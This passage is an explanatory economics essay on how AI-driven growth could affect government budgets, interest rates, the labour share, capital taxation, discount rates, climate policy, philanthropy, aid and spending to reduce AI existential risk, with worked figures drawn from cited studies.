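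These studies mostly consider modest increases in growth, but growth of 10% a year could improve the budget very quickly. The US government spends about 20% of GDP on everything except interest and collects 17.5%. If revenue kept pace with output while that spending grew by 6% a year after inflation, the primary deficit would disappear within four years, though interest costs could undo this improvement. Under the standard formula, with ρ at 1% and a constant population, r is one percentage point above g if γ is 1 and eleven points above it if γ is 2. With γ at 2, once the government had refinanced its debt, it would need a primary surplus of 11% of GDP to keep a debt of 100% of GDP at that level.

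In Maresca's second model, by contrast, bond buyers gain little from the growth. With a safe rate near zero and output growing by 11% a year, the debt ratio would shrink by about a tenth annually. The debt would then be easiest to repay in an economy where many voters had good reason to demand more public spending.

### Higher rates without the growth

Investors lend across borders, so a boom in one country can raise interest rates in countries that do not share in it. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, calls this the "r without g" scenario. It draws on a 2025 paper by Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub, in which the long-run real rate balances the wealth people want to hold against the supply of shares, buildings and government debt. AI would add to that supply, because companies would become more valuable and data centres need financing.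 It would also reduce the wealth people want to hold, because faster growth shifts income towards younger workers, who save less than older people. The paper estimates that slower productivity growth since the 1950s lowered rates by 118 basis points, so a full recovery would raise them by about as much.

Public debt is 113% of GDP in France and 135% in Italy. If their growth didn't change, the debt equation implies that a rise of 118 basis points in interest rates would cost France about 1.3% of GDP a year and Italy about 1.6% once they had refinanced their debt. They would have to cover this through higher taxes or lower spending.

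Silicon Continent warns that Europe may adopt AI slowly, as it did earlier information technology. Strict employment protection made it expensive for firms to reorganise, so they specialised in industries that changed less. A country can avoid this without building its own AI models if its firms are quick to use models built elsewhere. A delay of a few years would do limited damage, because governments would still be paying the old interest rates on their existing debt.

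The danger also depends on whether AI raises rates at all. The newsletter treats extra saving by the rich as a minor effect, whereas in Caballero's model it eventually lowers the interest rate. If Caballero is right, countries left out of the boom could at least borrow cheaply. Korinek (2026), in the Bank of England lecture *Transformative AI*, considers the division of income between countries the most severe problem, and these countries would still face it. A government can tax AI profits easily only if the firms or their owners are within its reach. A poor country whose call centres lost their work to foreign AI would lose both wages and tax revenue.

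### Wages when machines can do every job

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, roughly 60% in the calculations above. It can fall sharply even while wages rise. Suppose an economy pays $60 in wages and $40 to the owners of capital. If income from machines then grows by 10% a year and total wages by 2%, after 25 years workers receive $98 and owners $433. Total wages have risen by 64%, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 18%. Trammell and Korinek show that the share would keep falling towards zero if machines could replace people in all production, because people could keep multiplying the machines but not the workers.

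Wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, and investment equips everyone, wages eventually return to their previous level. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average by specialising in what they do relatively well, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

Wages fall if robots draw capital away from people. A carpenter is productive partly because someone has invested in a workshop. If that money would earn more in robots, investors will stop replacing the carpenter's tools. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a model in which a fourfold rise in robot efficiency halves wages when capital earns a third of the income in the sector that employs people. Wages don't fall if the technology that helps workers improves at least half as fast as the robots do.

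Even then, people might keep some work that customers want a human to do. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and oversight of AI. They note that people still spend large sums on horses and sailboats, long after cars and motorboats replaced them for most purposes. But they say economic theory cannot predict what such old-fashioned services will be worth.

Dynan and colleagues count Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* among the predictions that nearly all income could go to capital. Trammell and Patel also expect people who lose their economic power to lose their political power. Taxing the owners of capital would then be an unreliable remedy, because the owners could get the taxes repealed. Trammell and Patel conclude that governments must redistribute capital itself.

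The main economic objection is the weak-links argument. Aghion, Jones and Jones found that the capital share could settle well below 100% even with nearly complete automation, because income goes to whichever essential tasks remain scarce. In the earlier example of computing and care, if people provided the care, their share of income would rise as computing became cheap. Trammell and Patel's prediction therefore requires machines to take over the last essential tasks too, or to offer substitutes that customers accept. Explosive growth depends on the same condition, so someone who expects growth of 30% a year should also expect a very low labour share.

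Another objection, this one to their political argument, is that owners powerful enough to repeal a tax might also be able to take back or dilute the public's shares. Dynan and colleagues think a government would find it harder to give up an ownership stake than to cut a tax rate, which needs only a president's support and a narrow majority in Congress. Even if they are right, the public could still lose its shares.

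### A tax system built on wages

Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings from work, raise about a third of US federal revenue, according to figures in CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). Individual income tax raises about half, much of it from wages, and corporate income tax raises 7%.

Rising inequality alone would not hurt the federal budget. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if the richest fifth of households received all the income from half a point of extra productivity growth, debt would be 49 points lower after thirty years instead of 39, because those households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for everyone. A shift from wages to capital would hurt the budget, because they put the effective tax rate on the new capital income at about 15%. Tax rules for new equipment are generous, investors can postpone tax on rising share prices, and some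 of the income is never taxed. In a scenario where the gains from a full point of extra growth go entirely to capital, debt falls by only 49 points, compared with 94 if the richest fifth receive the same gains partly as wages.

Government revenue can rise even when the average tax rate falls. In the example above, if the government takes 25% of wages and 15% of capital income, revenue drops from 21% to 17% of national income as the labour share falls from 60% to 18%. But national income rises more than fivefold, so revenue still more than quadruples. A shrinking labour share would cause a budget crisis only if growth were weak or if spending had to grow as fast as the economy.

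### Taxing capital, owning it or paying out cash

The simplest reform would be to raise existing taxes on capital. Dynan and colleagues describe proposals to increase the corporate tax rate and the top rate of income tax, and to end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. The usual objections are that people would save less and that capital would move abroad. Lower saving would do more harm in an automated economy, because it would slow growth permanently there. In the robot economy described earlier, a capital tax that cut saving from 30% of output to 25% would lower growth from 10% to 7.5%. The harm would be smaller if the government invested the revenue instead of spending it.

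Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood prefer taxes on consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), as Dynan and colleagues summarise it, they expect the capital share to approach 100% and governments to rely increasingly on consumption taxes, which would pay for a universal basic income. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same fraction whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also reaches wealth that people have accumulated but not yet spent. But very rich people spend little of what they earn. An owner who saves 80% of her income and pays a 20% tax on the rest pays only 4% of her income in tax, and she keeps whatever influence her wealth brings.

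Some proposals would tax AI specifically, for example through a charge on computing power. Governments would then have to decide what counts as AI, which would become harder as every industry adopted it. A related proposal would steer invention towards machines that make workers more valuable. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find this worthwhile when redistribution is costly, but less so as work becomes a smaller part of the economy, so it is better suited to the transition than to full automation.

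Public ownership avoids some of these problems because the public, as a shareholder, would share in any profits a company shifted to escape tax. If capital earned 80% of national income and a public fund owned a fifth of that capital, the fund would receive 16% of national income, nearly what US federal taxes raise now. Acquiring such a stake would be hard. Borrowing to buy shares would be a very large bet on their return, and if the government waited, prices might already reflect the boom and much of the gain might have gone to investors in private companies. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel.

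Governments could instead put shares in individual accounts. If people could sell the shares freely, some would sell early or invest badly, and ownership could become concentrated again. Permanently banning sales would make the accounts work much like a government pension.

Cash transfers would reach people without work most directly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, which is about 16% of this year's GDP. If the payment rose only with prices, it would cost about 6% of GDP after ten years of 10% growth, compared with 13% after ten years of 2% growth. But if it rose with average incomes, it would still cost 16%, however fast the economy grew.

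People might also prefer guaranteed jobs to cash payments. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% said a guaranteed public job was the best way to provide incomes in a largely automated economy, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. The economists surveyed last winter had the opposite preference. Care for old people and children could provide many public jobs that need little training or equipment, although robots may eventually do part of that work too.

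Fast growth would make most of these policies affordable as long as r didn't rise far above g, but it would not ensure that governments adopted them. The typical American's income has grown by more than 50% after inflation over the past half century, yet few voters support higher taxes or lower benefits. With growth of 2.5%, the budget outlook still depends heavily on interest rates and the cost of ageing. With growth of 10% and most income going to capital, a government could pay for much better services and a basic income. The harder question would be whether the owners of the machines could stop the government from taxing them.

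## Cost-benefit calculations: climate, aid and other long-term spending

A government that builds a sea wall or funds basic research pays now for benefits that mostly arrive decades later. Economists compare the two using a social discount rate, which marks down a benefit for every year of delay. Their main reason is that future people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. If AI made people much richer much sooner, the same reasoning would lead economists to place a lower value on many long-term projects.

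### A trillion dollars in fifty years

The usual formula for the social discount rate is the standard interest-rate formula without its risk terms. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, as before, it gives 3% when growth per person is 2% and 11% when growth is 10%. A sea wall that prevents $1 trillion of damage fifty years from now is worth about $223 billion today at the 3% rate and about $4 billion at the 11% rate. If the wall costs $50 billion, the government should build it in the slower-growing economy. In the faster-growing one, it could instead invest about $4 billion at 11%, which would grow to $1 trillion in fifty years, enough to cover the damage.

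This result holds for a fixed sum of money that goes to people who share in the growth. The table compares this benefit with other kinds, using the same values of ρ and γ.

| Benefit in fifty years | Value today if growth is 2% | Value today if growth is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed $1 trillion | $223 billion | $4 billion |
| A fixed share of output, worth $1 trillion if growth is 2% | $223 billion | $223 billion |
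| $1 trillion for people whose incomes never grow | $607 billion | $607 billion |
| One life saved, if a life is worth $10 million today | $7 million | $11 million |

After fifty years, an economy growing by 10% a year is about 55 times as large as one growing by 2%, so a flood can destroy far more. If the wall protects a fixed share of output, the higher discount rate exactly offsets this larger benefit when γ is 1. When γ is 2, the discount rate outweighs the benefit, and the wall is worth $82 billion in the slower economy but only $1.5 billion in the faster one.

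People whose incomes never grow will value an extra dollar in fifty years as much as they do now, apart from time preference. If a government discounted the benefits of a flood wall for them using the national growth rate of 10%, it would undervalue the benefits fifty years away about 150-fold. Even so, it might help them more by investing the cost of the wall at 11% and giving them the proceeds, if they could trust later governments to pay.

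Extra years of life don't lose value in this way, so faster growth makes preventing a future death somewhat more valuable.

Because future growth is uncertain, a project's value should be averaged across the possible growth rates. This gives lower discount rates for more distant dates, for the same reason that a small chance of a boom barely moves bond yields. If growth of 2% and 10% are equally likely, the fixed $1 trillion is worth $114 billion, which implies a discount rate of 4.35%, well below the 7% midpoint of the two discount rates. For a benefit in a hundred years, the implied rate falls to 3.7%. Economists in last winter's survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. A boom with that probability can lower the value of any future benefit by at most 14%, so only someone nearly certain of a boom has grounds to write off long-term projects.

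### Climate policy with faster growth

Faster growth affects climate policy in several ways. A larger economy may emit more and has more to lose, but richer people can bear losses more easily, and better research could make clean energy cheaper. Few researchers have put fast AI growth into a model of climate costs. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, call the path from AI-driven growth to emissions "surprisingly underexplored". *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, is described as an "integrated assessment model", a term from climate economics, but it models computing power, automation and economic growth.

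Ye and colleagues add AI to DICE, a well-known model that weighs the damage from warming against the cost of preventing it. They compare DICE without extra AI growth to two futures, one where AI resembles earlier information technology and one where it resembles an industrial revolution. In the table, "weak policy" means a world carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year.

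| | DICE without extra AI growth | AI like earlier computing | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world GDP per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 under weak policy (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Damage from one more tonne in 2050, weak policy | $166 | $126 | $425 |
| Damage from one more tonne in 2100, weak policy | $492 | $376 | $4,107 |
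| Best carbon tax in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | – | about a fifth | about a quarter |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |

In the milder future, emissions are higher than they would be without AI, but each tonne does less damage because Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people adapt, for instance through better flood warnings. They estimate that AI could eventually reduce the damage done by 3°C of warming from 3.1% of output to 1.8%. In the faster future, emissions outweigh that benefit and warming reaches 4.2°C by 2100. Data centres and other AI equipment add 40 billion tonnes a year to emissions by then, about twice as much as growth in the rest of the economy adds.

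In this model, climate policy is still needed under fast growth, but its timing changes. With industrial-revolution growth, the best carbon tax is lower than in DICE at first and higher later, and emissions reach net zero by 2100 instead of falling only to 23% of their uncontrolled level. In 2050, the best policy spends 3 cents on cutting emissions per dollar of AI investment, compared with 16 cents in the milder future, though total spending on emissions cuts is larger. Climate policy and AI investment support each other, because less warming protects the income that AI produces. Keeping warming below 2°C raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%.

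The weak-policy results are better read as a warning than as a forecast. The carbon price would be only about $43 in 2100, when voters would be many times richer than today and could easily afford more. The model also fixes in advance how quickly equipment becomes cleaner. AI applications cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, but AI does no research to speed up improvements in solar power or batteries. AI would have to cut the economy's carbon intensity by about 90% to cancel out its own effect on emissions in the faster scenario. Ye and colleagues consider that unrealistic, which is probably true if AI only improves logistics and heating, but less obviously true if it can do most scientific work.

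Even in their faster scenario, growth is below the 6% to 10% that would count as transformative. At 10%, the choice of γ would matter even more, because damage in DICE is a percentage of output. With γ at 1, losing a given percentage matters as much in a rich world as in a poor one. With γ at 2, it matters less as the world gets richer, so most of the remaining case for cutting emissions would rest on deaths, irreversible losses and people the growth didn't reach.

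### Give now or invest

Charitable donors face the same calculation. In a 2020 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Philip Trammell discussed "patient philanthropy", investing a donation for decades or centuries before giving it away. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $125,000 in a century.

Investment growth alone doesn't justify waiting to give, because the recipients may also get richer. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* uses a toy model in which, with γ = 1, waiting does more good if the investment grows faster than the recipients' consumption. By the standard formula, if everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, returns exceed that rate by ρ, the compensation investors want for their impatience. A donor who cares equally about people at all dates can collect this compensation on behalf of future recipients. With ρ = 1%, a gift does 22% more good if the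 donor waits twenty years.

AI could greatly widen the gap between investment returns and the growth of recipients' consumption, or reverse it. If investments earned 11% a year while poor people's consumption grew by 2%, waiting twenty years would make a gift six times as useful. If poor countries caught up quickly and their consumption grew by 15% a year instead, the same delay would cut the gift's usefulness by more than half. For a donor who expects a boom, the best time to give therefore depends on who will share in it.

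Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that poor people who received the money now could invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits is overriding their judgement about their own lives. This objection is strong when the delayed help is for people alive today, but weaker when it is for people not yet born. A larger fund in 2046 also can't help a child who dies of malaria next year. If she would otherwise have lived to share in an AI boom, saving her now is worth more than the usual estimates suggest.

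The right time to give also depends on other donors. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies donors who fund the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient donors have an advantage because they can spend first and leave later needs to the others.

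Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has recently chosen to spend faster. It began 2026 by committing $175 million to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, then raised the amount to $1 billion in July. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that it did so mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, which would use up the cheapest ways to save lives. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well. The funder will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit.

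The prospect of transformative AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving expects that AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later. This assumes that poor people share in the gains, directly or through transfers.

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* discusses an estimate that new AI wealth could bring $40 billion a year in giving, about five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That money may not arrive. At the assumed spending rate of about 10% a year, donors would need roughly $400 billion, and their wealth depends on the value of two companies. Meanwhile, OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that government aid will fall by 6.9% in 2026, the third annual fall in a row, with the poorest countries losing most.

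### Would poor countries share in the growth?

Early evidence on AI use is discouraging for the poorest countries. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), finds that two in three people use AI tools in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. But nearly 70% of the world's AI users live in developing countries, so the gap is mainly between the poorest countries and everyone else. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that without strong policies, AI could reverse the long narrowing of differences between countries.

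The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that use of Anthropic's AI rises strongly with national income. It cites electricity and the combustion engine as a precedent, since they brought modern growth to some countries and left others far behind. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that imported technology has often made poor countries more dependent, and that more capable AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Usage figures and history are not conclusive evidence that this will happen, because adoption can spread quickly. If machines did most work, owning or taxing them would also matter more than using a chatbot.

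Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which offers $10–30 million for work on global health and transformative AI, describes two possible futures. In one, explosive growth makes it technically possible to end poverty rapidly, and the remaining obstacle is getting the money to people. In the other, AI removes a usual step in economic development, because companies move factories back to rich countries and automate the service jobs they used to send abroad. It suggests projects such as researching tax systems that don't depend on wages and preparing hospitals to test AI-designed medicines.

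Some programmes would lose value if the boom reached everyone. The forum post *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health* argues that donors who expect fast growth should be less excited about deworming, whose economic benefits arrive over many years as higher earnings. But if γ is 1, a programme that raises a person's income by 5% adds the same amount of wellbeing at any income level. The argument therefore holds only if γ is higher, or if AI does the work and healthier workers no longer earn more. Neither condition would reduce the value of lifesaving programmes in the same way.

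### National growth or single programmes

In 2020, well before most economists took an AI boom seriously, Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued in *Growth and the case against randomista development* that donors were neglecting growth. They criticised funding only programmes that researchers can test in randomised trials, such as bednets, deworming and cash grants, because such programmes explain very little of why some countries are rich and others poor. In a survey of 4,000 people in India about how they had escaped poverty, only three credited a charity.

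Hillebrandt and Halstead start their comparison with the Graduation programme, which gives very poor families livestock or other assets, training and support. Trials suggest that $1,000 spent on it produces about $1,600 in benefits. India's economic reforms brought faster growth worth about $3.6 trillion. They borrow an example from the development economist Lant Pritchett, who supposes that the Ford Foundation gave $36 million to an Indian think tank that promoted reform.

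| | Gift made the think tank succeed | Think tank made reform happen | Expected benefit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% more likely | 10% more likely | $180 billion | 5,000 |
| Pessimistic | 10% more likely | 1% more likely | $3.6 billion | 100 |
| Graduation programme | – | – | – | 1.6 |

The gift would need to raise the chance of reform by only about one in 60,000 to match the Graduation programme. The weakness of this calculation is that Pritchett chose a reform that worked. By Hillebrandt and Halstead's figures, the twenty largest growth accelerations gained countries $30 trillion, while the twenty largest slowdowns cost them $35 trillion. If outside advice were as likely to cause a slowdown as an acceleration, its expected value would be about zero or negative. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who helped popularise randomised trials, argue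 that experts know very little about how to speed up growth. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that China, India and Vietnam changed policy partly on economists' advice and then grew much faster, and that economists are better at predicting collapses than booms. They also give assumptions under which tested programmes do about as well as promoting growth.

Pritchett writes in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend* that donors began shifting towards targeted programmes when researchers had run only a handful of randomised trials. Their preference therefore didn't originally come from evidence that these programmes worked better.

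An AI boom could strengthen or weaken the case for promoting growth. If the boom will reach a country within ten years regardless of government policy, reform now brings only ten years of extra income. But if it will reach only countries with reliable electricity and open markets, reform could determine whether a country takes part. Reforms that prepare a country for export manufacturing would be a poor choice if robots were about to take over that work.

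### Spending to make AI safer

Survival, unlike a fixed future sum, becomes more valuable when growth is faster. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

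The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones derives the condition

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the result is 1.8%.

In the main case, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

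| Change from the main case | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| As many future people count as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

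These percentages look too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the average American about $88,000 in consumption, but lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model treats ten years as one period but measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so it compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

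With matching units, the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Counting future people is the only change in the table that would justify any spending, at about 5% of GDP a year. A higher risk would also justify spending. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 5% risk would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year in the main case, even if only people now alive count. Jones maintains in the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases considered, but after the units are corrected, that conclusion requires a larger risk or more effective spending than the main case assumes.

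The first few billion dollars could plausibly be spent more effectively, since the assumption concerns a whole year's GDP and implies little about smaller amounts. Spending 0.1% of US GDP, about $30 billion, costs roughly $85 per person. With a life valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about one in 120,000.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They consider it a better guide for democracies than arguments based on the vast number of possible future people, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. For AI, the justified budget depends on how much risk each extra dollar removes. Nobody has measured this, so Jones assumes a value.
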